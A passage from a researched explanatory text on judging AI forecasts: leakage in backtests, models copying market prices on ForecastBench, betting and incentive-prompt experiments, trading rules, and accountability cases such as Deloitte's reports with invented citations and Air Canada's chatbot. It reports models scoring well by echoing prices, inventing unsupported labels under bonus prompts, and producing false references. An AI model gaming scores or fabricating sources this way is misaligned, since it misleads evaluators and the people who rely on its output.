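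Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages supposedly older than 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no such meaning before the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Even correctly dated results can hint at what happened next, because a current search engine ranks old articles by what later proved important. A model's training data may also extend past its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-4o with a knowledge cutoff of November 2023, a month later than its official one, and it gave the date of a meeting held that November. They add that earlier reports could have been enough to guess the date.

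ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments prevent these leaks by collecting forecasts before the events. Organizers still have to resolve the questions correctly. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament, and Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for an automated system that resolved questions by searching.

### What models add to a market price

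A model can copy other people's forecasts even when the questions are about future events. In 2025, GPT-4.5 ranked first among models on ForecastBench's market questions. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some referred to them in their explanations.

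Copying the price works because the prices are accurate. Dominus compared runs of ForecastBench's own models, which had no outside tools, with and without the price. Their typical results correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50 percent, and 0.102 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored better, at about 0.085.

Among 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, Dominus found 442 that were reliably less accurate than the market. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have counted as reliably more accurate if tested alone. Dominus describes the standard as the price forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and slightly more accurate. About a quarter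 of the entries on the leaderboard did better than a forecaster who copied the older price would have. This is a modest achievement for a system with web access, because it could have looked up the newer price.

A forecast can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. Suppose the market gives 50 percent to every event in a group, but half the events have a 60 percent chance and half have a 40 percent chance. A model gives 90 percent to the likelier events and 10 percent to the others. Its expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25. Correcting the exaggeration, as with forecaster C's rain forecasts, changes the model's forecasts to 60 and 40 percent and improves its score to 0.24, because the model distinguishes events to which the market gives the same probability.

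*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, measures how much information forecasts add to the market price. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the market price, then added a model's forecast and calculated how much the average log score improved. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 resolved forecasts, the improvement was roughly 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding the July 2024 superforecasters' forecasts instead improved the score by about 0.09.

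Separating events that the market puts at 50 percent into groups with chances of about 52 and 48 percent would give an improvement of 0.001. Separating them into groups of about 71 and 29 percent would give an improvement of 0.09.

Vaticinus builds forecasting systems, so its result needs an independent check. Dominus's analysis is only a partial check because it uses the same public data and its author is anonymous. It also finds that most models do not improve on the market. However, it shows Cassi and the superforecasters beating the market by similar margins, which does not support a large human lead over the best AI systems. Both analyses can be right, since the preprint mainly covers general-purpose models with standard prompts. The preprint reports slightly larger contributions from systems that outside developers had equipped with research tools, but describes that evidence as fragile.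 The human figure is also uncertain because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions.

Whether a system copies market prices matters most to people whose questions have no market. There will probably never be a market on the engineer's bridge, so a system that scores well by copying prices could do much worse there. The contest with the Pros is better evidence for such a user because the bots could not see the human forecasts they were measured against, though they could still find markets elsewhere on some of the topics.

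### How far a ranking can be trusted

The spring contest between Pros and bots had 99 questions and an interval of 3.6 points either side of the average. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so if the true gap is 1.25 points, Metaculus would need about

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

for the interval to be that narrow. This is more than eight seasons, and the systems would change in the meantime. Rankings of individual entries are less certain still. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster loses to a somewhat noisy one in 24 percent of 50-question tournaments.

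Metaculus gives some questions in its bot tournament less weight because their outcomes may have a common cause. A common cause also helps bold forecasters win. ForecastBench asks many questions of a few kinds. In an early list that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half of the about 6,400 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and protests.

A forecaster with a good average score can also do poorly on the questions that matter. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions has a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance questions scores about 0.10. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, but an insurer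 would want the first.

Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that decision makers need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances, as well as its probability. AI systems may be more useful here than their scores suggest, because they can answer follow-up questions cheaply. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the startup FutureSearch offers one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

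### A record belongs to one version

A good track record, like a bet or a reputation, can give listeners a reason to rely on a number they cannot check. A stake is evidence that the bettor is sincere, whereas a track record shows how often similar estimates proved right. Relying on a track record, like following Savage's advice to choose experts by their past results, works only if the next forecast comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

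The source of a language model's forecast includes the prompt and settings as well as the model. Lu gave OpenAI's o3 the same news articles with two different prompts. The model scored 0.135 when asked directly for a forecast and 0.199 when asked to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened. In the spring Metaculus season, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 peer-score points per question with a setting that allows longer reasoning, and 4.6 with the standard setting. A company that reads about the 11.3-point result but uses the standard setting is relying on the record of a different system.

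A newer version of a model won't necessarily match the older one's forecasting record either. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested older and newer versions of Claude on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, giving the models only the questions. On the later events, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.192 and Opus 4.1 had 0.183, a small but reliable difference in favour of the older model, even though the newer model's training data ran to August 2025 and could have included some of the outcomes. The order might change with web search, which the models lacked, so the result is a reason to test each upgrade rather than to avoid upgrading.

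Tournament records often combine results from different versions of a bot. Metaculus let bot makers change their models and prompts during the season, so a final score may not describe the bot in its current form. Published scores may also change after forecasting stops. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench's 100-point scale fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the formula that converts scores to this scale, which depends on the average difficulty of all market questions so far.

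A model's record is more useful than a person's in one respect. If a developer keeps the weights, prompt and tools fixed, every customer can use a copy of the system that earned the score and ask it many questions at once.

### Questions that resolve late or never

Tournaments favour questions that resolve soon, because organisers and entrants want results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are mostly those with the shortest horizons. A high score on three-month forecasts is weak evidence about the quality of ten-year forecasts, for which there may be no recent news or market to consult.

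Scoring long-range questions as they resolve can reward the wrong forecaster. Suppose 100 events each have a 20 percent chance of happening within five years. After one year, perhaps four have happened, and only those four questions have resolved, because the other events could still happen. On these four, a forecaster who honestly said 20 percent has a Brier score of 0.64, while one who said 90 percent for every event scores 0.01, and lower is better. After five years, the honest forecaster can expect an average of 0.16 over all 100 questions, and the other 0.65. An organiser can prevent this by waiting until the deadline to score any of the questions.

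A conditional question is about what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether the shopkeeper's sales will fall if the council extends the bridge repairs. If the council does not extend them, nobody can score the forecast. When such a condition comes true one time in ten, a tester needs about 2,000 questions to get 200 scored forecasts. Those 200 scores do not show how good the other forecasts were.

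In November 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the article thought the systems were improving but still behind the best people. This is a second-hand account of older models, but it is a reason not to assume that a system's record on ordinary questions applies to conditional ones.

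Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision maker what effect a decision would have. Hard winters, for example, may both delay repairs and keep customers at home, so that sales fall in years when the council extends the work. A forecast of lower sales in those years would be right, even though the extension didn't cause the fall. To separate cause from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Such experiments can show whether a model mistakes a condition for a cause, but the game is much simpler than a real town.

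### Consistency checks

A tester can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another before any outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a closed bridge will reopen by 1 June and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that it will reopen by 1 July. Reopening by 1 June also counts as reopening by 1 July, so the July probability cannot be lower, and at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

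Correcting such a contradiction can improve the score whatever the outcome. The table shows the two forecasts' combined Brier score before and after changing both to 55 percent.

| When the bridge reopens | Forecasts of 60 and 50 percent | Forecasts of 55 and 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 June | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Between 1 June and 1 July | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| After 1 July | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The same method works for conditional forecasts. If a model gives a 30 percent chance of a wet spring, an 80 percent chance of delay if the spring is wet and a 30 percent chance of delay otherwise, then its overall chance of delay should be

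0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the model gives 60 percent when asked directly, the tester has found an error before the weather is known. Such contradictions are a practical concern, since Paleka and colleagues describe the models of 2025 as not very consistent.

Passing the consistency check is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a good score. Suppose the bridge has a 20 percent chance of reopening by June and a 40 percent chance by July. Forecasts of 90 and 95 percent are consistent, but their expected total Brier score is 1.19, while inconsistent forecasts of 30 and 25 percent have a better expected total of 0.43. The check rules out some combinations of forecasts but can't show which of the rest fits the bridge. A developer who trained a model only to be consistent could meet that goal with a model that gives 50 percent for both questions.

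## Language models that bet, with fictional coins and with real money

A language model owns nothing it could lose in a bet, but its instructions can give it fictional money, and its owner can let it trade with real money. Unlike rewards in training, neither kind of bet changes the model's weights. Experiments with both can still show whether betting makes a model's estimates more accurate, or gives readers information that a plain answer would leave out.

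### A game with invented coins

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) is a small pilot study, with hypotheses registered in advance, in which language models bet on other models' answers. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is a prime number. Three other models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted which of the answers would be right. They saw each question and a short description of each of the six models, but not their names.

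In the control runs, the three predictors only had to say whether each answer would be right. In the betting runs, they also started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 coins on every prediction at even odds. The questions were split into four rounds of 25, and after each of the first three rounds the predictors learned which answers had been right. Each predictor completed three runs of each kind, so each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

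The betting runs were right 81.5 percent of the time and the control runs 79.1 percent, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The p-value may even overstate the evidence, because repeated runs of one model tend to score similarly. Grok's three betting runs, for example, all scored between 82.2 and 82.4 percent.

| Round | Control runs, percent right | Betting runs, percent right |
|---|---|---|
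| 1 | 79.4 | 75.3 |
| 2 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| 3 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| 4 | 82.3 | 87.2 |

The betting runs improved by 12 percentage points between the first round and the last, compared with 2.9 points for the control runs, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). But part of the larger gain comes from a worse start, because predictors with coins were less accurate than those without in the first round, before they had seen any results.

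The predictors could do well just by learning which models were strong and which were weak. Four of the six models answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22 and 38 percent correctly. A predictor that always expected the four strong models to be right and the two weak ones to be wrong would have scored 86.2 percent, better than the average in either condition. Predictors in the betting runs came closer to this rule, expecting a right answer from the weak models about 31 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent in the control runs.

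### What the size of a bet revealed

The coins had a clearer use as a sign of confidence.

| Coins bet | Predictions | Percent right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0 |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1 |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8 |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Predictions backed by more than 10,000 coins made up 42 percent of the total, and about 90 percent of them were right. The rest were right 75 percent of the time, so a reader could have used bet size to decide which predictions to check.

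Growing balances explain some of this pattern. With a million coins for 150 predictions, the average bet in the first round could not exceed 6,667 coins. By the last round the average balance was 4.3 million, which allowed an average bet of up to about 28,700. Larger bets therefore probably came mostly from later rounds, when the predictors were more accurate anyway. That could explain much of the 89 percent but not the 98.8 percent, because no betting run got more than 89.3 percent right in any round.

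A bet is also harder to interpret than a probability. A player who cares only about the expected final balance should bet the maximum on the predictions it is surest of and one coin on each of the others. A more cautious player would spread the coins out. A bet of 40,000 coins could mean 80 percent confidence from one model and 99 percent from another, and a user would have to score many past bets to learn what each model's bets mean. In the first round of one run, Qwen bet a single coin on every prediction, although 70 percent of them were right. Asking for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score would avoid this problem, and Todasco suggests proper scoring rules for future versions of the game.

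### Whether the models cared about losing

The two conditions differed in more than the coins. The control prompt described the model as a careful forecaster whose goal was to make as many right predictions as possible, while the betting prompt described it as "an expert gambler" whose goal was the largest possible balance. In the betting runs, the model also had to place a bet with each prediction and was shown its new balance after each round. Any of these changes could have affected accuracy. A model that must choose a bet may reason more about how likely each answer is, and a balance sums up a round of results in one number.

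To isolate the effect of the coins, a researcher would need one group that states its confidence without any mention of money and another that sees a running score but doesn't bet. Camerer and Hogarth similarly asked for the effects of the scoring rule and payment to be separated in the experiment where students received both together.

The game also provides almost no evidence about how models react to losing. A run would have ended if the balance fell below one coin, but no predictor ended a round with a loss, and the average final balance was 6.7 million coins. Todasco acknowledges that he did little to convince the models that the coins mattered. The original third predictor, Kimi K2 Thinking, kept stalling in the betting runs, so he replaced it with Qwen. The questions had fixed answers that a program could check, so the game did not test how well models forecast world events.

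### Tips and threats in the instructions

Other researchers have promised models rewards or threatened them with penalties, usually by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. After a social media post claimed that tipping improved a chatbot's answers, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested offers from $1 to $1,000 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now long out of date.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested 23 newer models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including sums, small sudokus and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised money for each right answer, some told the model to behave like a human participant, and some did both. None of these prompts changed performance significantly. With a neutral prompt, the models already got every sum right but solved only 25 percent of the sudokus, so they had plenty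 of room to improve on the sudokus but none on the sums.

The large bonus in Nairobi made students spend longer on the problems. Belotti and colleagues limited how much a promised payment could have the same effect on models. They capped each model's answer, including its reasoning, at 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) and set adjustable models to reason at a high level whatever the prompt promised. The result therefore doesn't show whether a promised payment would make a model reason for longer without a cap. Users who want more reasoning can usually get it by changing a setting and paying for the extra computing.

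Stated incentives can change a model's answers when they suggest what kind of answer the user wants. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. Some texts didn't mention an occupation and might say only that the person had joined a choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, among other things, using only the text, so the correct label for these was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave the celebrity's occupation instead.

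Promising a bonus for every specific label raised the rate of such unsupported answers by 12.4 percentage points. The bonus was an improper rule because it rewarded definite answers whether or not the text supported them. A warning that inaccurate annotators "are removed from the project" was meant to encourage accuracy but raised the rate by 8.7 points, perhaps because 98.6 percent of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. A sentence stating that the person in the text was not the celebrity eliminated the errors.

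Promised praise had a similar effect on style in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025). GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, solved maths problems after reading that it would earn praise for either caution or confidence. It hedged in 13 to 17 percent of its answers when promised praise for caution and in 4 percent when promised praise for confidence. With a medium amount of reasoning, its accuracy was the same under both prompts. With more reasoning, it solved 19 of 24 problems under the cautious prompt and 16 of 24 under the confident one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

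A model can recognise an incentive without changing its behaviour to earn the reward. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models acted as auditors while a client's chief financial officer or a partner in their own firm pressed them to change a judgment. Adding a hint about a future job or promotion never made them give way more often. The closed commercial models nearly always identified the client's job hint as a threat and usually reported it to someone more senior, as auditing standards prescribe. However, both hints also praised the model, and adding a harmless sentence to the partner's message was enough to make models give way less often, so the experiment cannot precisely isolate the effect of the hint.

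### Why an accurate forecaster can lose money

When a model trades with real money, someone gains or loses, but the profit depends on how the trader sizes the bets as well as on how accurate the forecasts are. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with an event that has three possible outcomes, A, B and C. A contract on each outcome pays one dollar if that outcome occurs.

The forecaster in their example is badly wrong, but the market is slightly worse. The squared gaps from the true probabilities add up to 0.9176 for her forecast and 0.98 for the prices. She still loses money if she bets by the Kelly criterion, a 1956 formula that maximizes the long-run growth of wealth if the bettor's probabilities are true. Under this formula, she divides her money among the three outcomes in proportion to her forecast, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier market example.

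With one dollar, she buys 0.8 contracts on A, 3.2 on B and 0.4 on C. Holding one contract on every outcome would cost a dollar and always return a dollar, so subtracting one from each number gives her net bet on that outcome. In the table, a minus sign means a bet against the outcome.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
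| True probability | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Kelly position | −0.20 | +2.20 | −0.60 | |
| Average gain | +0.14 | 0 | −0.42 | **−0.28** |
| Twice (forecast − price) | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 | |
| Average gain | +0.224 | 0 | −0.084 | **+0.14** |

She correctly thinks A is overpriced, but she wrongly thinks C is too. The Kelly formula sizes bets by the ratio of forecast to price. Her forecast is 60 percent below the price for C but only 20 percent below it for A, so she bets three times as heavily against C. She loses an average of 28 cents per dollar.

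If she instead makes each position twice the difference between forecast and price, she bets more against A, where the difference is larger, and gains 14 cents on average. Doubling or halving all three positions would only double or halve the gain.

This second method works whenever the forecast is more accurate than the price. Let p be the forecast for an outcome, q its price and t its true probability. A position of 2(p − q) gains 2(p − q)(t − q) on average, and multiplying out the squares shows that

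2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is the score gap, or how much better the forecast's expected Brier score is than the price's. The last term is the squared distance between forecast and price. Summed over the three outcomes, the score gap is 0.98 − 0.9176 = 0.0624 and the squared distance is 0.0776, for a total of 0.14. The squared distance is never negative, so a forecaster who is more accurate than the price makes money on average if she can trade at the quoted price without fees.

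The formula also shows how a forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market. In the earlier case, she says 0.9, the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. Her score gap on the "yes" contract is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, but the squared distance adds 0.16, so she gains 0.08. Under Hanson's trading rule, the price would rise as she bought, which would exactly cancel the extra gain. She would lose an average of 0.29b by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9. But Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, where a small trade hardly moves the price, so a profit there is weaker evidence of accuracy than a profit under Hanson's rule.

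On a single yes-or-no contract, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price can't choose the wrong side. When she bets on many contracts, she can still lose money, because she may be more accurate overall but stake the most where she is wrong. Gu and colleagues prove that only the betting method that matches the scoring rule guarantees an average profit to every forecaster who beats the market under that rule, apart from trivial changes to the method such as scaling every bet.

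They also tested several betting methods on 94,453 past forecasts from 18 combinations of model and prompt, with matching prices from Kalshi and Polymarket. Five of the 18 combinations were more accurate than the market, and with the method based on the Brier score, their simulated returns ranged from 26 to 39 percent of the money spent. Another five were less accurate than the market but still made a profit with this method, although only one of those profits was reliably different from zero. The other eight lost between 0.2 and 7 percent. The Kelly formula did much worse, and many of the models lost their entire simulated balance using it.

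Even the most accurate entry beat the market's average score by less than 0.01, so the results are consistent with the finding that most models add very little to a market price. The simulation also assumed that a bot could buy as much as it wanted without moving the price. In a thinly traded market, a large order could move the price enough to erase a small advantage.

### A month on Kalshi

Gu and colleagues had Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026 to test whether the method would work despite fees and scarce sellers. The program checked prices every two hours, got probabilities from the model and adjusted its positions. The account started with $200 and ended with $360.67, after $26.31 in fees. The program attempted 396 trades but found a seller at the required price for only 236.

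The return was 80 percent, but it falls to 24.2 percent without the three best and three worst trades, so most of the profit came from a handful of trades among 129 markets. Another month could easily turn out very differently, even if those trades reflected skill at finding a few badly mispriced contracts rather than luck.

One live trade shows where such a profit can come from. Kalshi offered a contract on whether the American oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced a large release of oil, so traders expected the level to fall. On 30 March, the model's output included two relevant facts: the official weekly report measures the reserve on Friday mornings, and the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only on the Friday the report would cover. The program bought 81 contracts at 12 cents and sold them at 87 cents after the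 report showed no change. Two days earlier, it had bet the other way, and those trades reduced its profit on this market from $60.75 to $45.65.

The month was a feasibility test, as the researchers acknowledge. They ran one model with one betting method, so the result cannot show that another method would have done worse. They chose only markets due to close within two weeks and left out a category in which language models had performed poorly. They also dropped a market on the month's "top AI model" because its rules did not specify which ranking would decide the winner. Forecasting tournaments usually penalize entrants for skipping questions, but traders can ignore the hard ones, so a trading record is little evidence of how well a trader would forecast the questions they avoided. One of the paper's authors works for Kalshi Research, and Kalshi benefits if people believe that good forecasters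 can make money on its site.

### The winners people hear about

Some AI companies report much larger winnings. Hindustan Times wrote in September 2026 that FutureSearch had gained 6 percent since June on a Kalshi portfolio of $100,000. The article also said that a developer at its competitor Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen.

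These cases became news because the bots' owners made money. People whose bots lose money have less reason to tell a reporter, and nobody has published the results of everyone who tried. Gu and colleagues cite a public leaderboard on which every AI trader lost money, though several forecast more accurately than the market.

A huge return is not conclusive evidence of skill either. Suppose someone starts with $35 and makes only fair bets, without fees, until he has lost it all or reached $1.94 million. He succeeds about once in 55,000 attempts, however he divides the money between bets. If a million people tried this, about 18 would succeed by luck, and millions of Americans use Kalshi and Polymarket. Few of them bet this way, though, and a trader who wins across hundreds of unrelated markets is unlikely to owe it all to luck. Judging Summer's skill would require the individual bets as well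 as the final sum.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million said he could not do it again. His AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi, and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. If enough accurate bots trade in a market, they correct its prices, and their profits fall even though their forecasts are just as good. Competition would not worsen a model's Brier score, so the score is a better way to track the model's accuracy over time.

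### The owner bears the loss

When a model loses money on Kalshi, its owner's balance shrinks. The model does not change, and the company that developed it has usually collected its fee for the computing. The owner can change the size of the bets or stop trading, but he also has a reason to improve the system, as a developer does after a poor tournament score. Startups can, for example, give a bot a snapshot of old data and see how different instructions would have altered its forecast of a past event, as Hindustan Times describes. Losses can improve forecasts in this way, although the model itself has nothing at stake.

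An owner may draw the wrong conclusion from a loss, though. The owner of the accurate forecaster in the three-outcome example would lose 28 cents per dollar with the Kelly formula and might discard a forecaster that was better than the market. Someone with a less accurate model might keep it because its large disagreements with the market price happened to make money. An owner can avoid both mistakes by recording the probabilities and scoring them separately from the trades.

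Profits also take a long time to reveal a small advantage. Suppose a bot buys contracts at 50 cents that pay a dollar 52 percent of the time. It gains 2 cents per contract on average, but each result differs from that average by about 50 cents. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the owner needs about

(2 × 50 / 2)² = 2,500 independent bets.

At the Kalshi trial's pace of 129 markets in 26 days, this would take nearly a year and a half, and the owner would probably have changed the model by then.

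Market prices can improve even if the owner learns nothing, because an account that loses money has less and less influence on them, as Ben's did. The effect depends on the size of the account. An owner who starts with $35 has little to lose, and his bets hardly affect the price of a busy contract until he has won much more.

A visible stake of this kind can also reassure other people. When FutureSearch bets its own money on a forecast, the bet is evidence that the company believes the number, like the geologist's shares in the well. But most questions from customers have no market, so the company cannot bet on its answers. If the shopkeeper orders too much stock because of a forecast he bought about the bridge, he pays for the unsold goods, and FutureSearch's Kalshi account doesn't change.

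## Who answers for a model's estimate in professional work

When the shopkeeper buys a forecast from a forecasting company, he can at least look up the company's scores. In professional work, a model's figure or claim often reaches people inside a consultant's report or on a company's website. Nobody has scored it, and readers may not know that a model produced it, so they have to rely on whoever put it there.

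Two cases are well documented. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that contained errors, mostly false references. A Canadian ruling of 2024 concerned an airline's chatbot that had misstated the airline's refund policy. Neither case involved a probability forecast. A third case, from Western Australia in 2026, did involve estimates, but of costs rather than probabilities.

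### Invented sources in a government review

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a largely automated system that penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system worked as intended.

After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. The book did not exist, and according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Rudge found up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a judge.

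Generative AI probably caused the errors. Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that Deloitte's staff had used it to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. The department had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code, and it complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling it that AI was involved. Deloitte acknowledged that its staff had not followed the firm's policy on informing clients.

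The department demanded back the final instalment of the fee (A$97,587, about 22 percent of the total), and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had refunded it. In its apology letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December, the partner in charge was leaving the firm, and the department's head believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The Department of Finance had also written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about its work.

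A language model could not have repaid a fee or lost a partnership. But these consequences followed from false references that an outsider happened to recognise, and did not depend on whether Deloitte's conclusions about the welfare system were right.

Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not change the findings. That may be true, because much of the review relied on interviews and technical analysis. However, Rudge pointed out in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* that the new version replaced single false references with five or more real ones. He concluded that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Readers normally assume that an author has consulted the works cited in footnotes, so the false footnotes made the claims look better supported than they were.

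Reviewers working under Deloitte's chief risk officer then checked the documents, but mistakes remained. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) gives about 194,670 payment suspensions for October to December 2024 and a monthly average of 48,667. That average is the total divided by four, but the period is three months, so it should be 64,890. The monthly average for demerit points has the same error. These are background figures, and there is no evidence that a model produced them, but they show that a review prompted by bad citations can miss arithmetic errors. The department published a further corrected version of the longer final report in February 2026.

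Deloitte also limited its responsibility in the statement. It gave no warranty that its sources were accurate and said it had not tried to verify the academic literature independently unless otherwise noted. It accepted no duty of care to anyone except the Australian government. A benefit recipient who lost money because the review had missed a fault would have to overcome that disclaimer to claim anything from Deloitte.

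### An airline answers for its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

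In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

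The case is often cited in discussions of AI, but Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The tribunal's reasoning would apply either way, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website.

The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a probability. Moffatt had to show that the chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and the airline's written policy showed that it was. Suppose the chatbot had given a flight an 80 percent chance of leaving on time, and the flight was late. As with a rain forecast, one late flight would do little to prove the estimate wrong, and a single passenger would not have the records of other flights. A tribunal could ask whether the airline had taken reasonable care, for example by scoring the chatbot's earlier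 forecasts. That would be a form of process accountability for the operator rather than the model.

Damages also give an operator little reason to test its system if few people claim them. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 customers $650 each and ten of them pursue a claim, the operator pays $6,500 for a loss of $650,000. It would save money by skipping a $20,000 test that could have prevented the error. If a chatbot wrongly told customers that no refund was available, they might never learn of the mistake, so the penalty would also be one-sided, like the liability for credit ratings.

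### Cost estimates with the wrong totals

The government of Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 to estimate the costs of merging two or all three of the University of Western Australia, Curtin University and Murdoch University. Lucas and Guthrie (2026), in *Magic pudding. Deloitte's three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover*, date the commission to 2025. In October 2026, critics found false references and wrong sums in Deloitte's report.

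Two of the sums come from UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises a Guardian investigation. All amounts are in millions of Australian dollars.

| Merger and scenario | Costs listed | Correct total | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and Western Australia, high cost | 514 + 145 | 659 | 399 |
| All three universities, low cost | 396 + 116 | 512 | 823 |

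Deloitte said in the report that it had used generative AI to gather and summarise research and to proofread, and one web address still contained data showing that it came from ChatGPT. This does not establish that AI caused the wrong totals, since someone could have copied from the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

The government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the modelling or conclusions. That is possible if they occurred only when somebody copied results into the report. But the printed totals could still mislead a reader. The listed costs put the cheapest version of the three-way merger A$147 million below the most expensive version of the two-way merger, while the printed totals make it look about twice as expensive.

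The state ordered Deloitte to revise the report and demanded the whole fee back. In November, it suspended the firm from most state government work for three months, and Deloitte had not yet repaid the fee, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. These penalties were tougher than the partial refund to the federal government, but they were again for mistakes that a reader could find with a calculator or a library catalogue.

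Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported that critics also attacked the report's assumptions and its "nice round numbers". The assumptions affect the estimate's accuracy more than the round numbers do, but nobody can compare the projected costs with real ones until years after a merger. At most one of the proposed mergers will go ahead, so the true costs of the others will never be known. Nobody can fully score a range of low, medium and high costs, either, unless its author says how likely the true cost is to fall within it.

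A provincial government in Canada had a similar problem with a Deloitte report on health staffing. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several false studies that carried the names of real researchers. To judge from these cases whether penalties work, we would need to know how many errors the firm made before and after it was penalized. Its staff may also have started work on the Western Australian estimates before the federal scandal.

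### Do accountable people catch a machine's mistakes?

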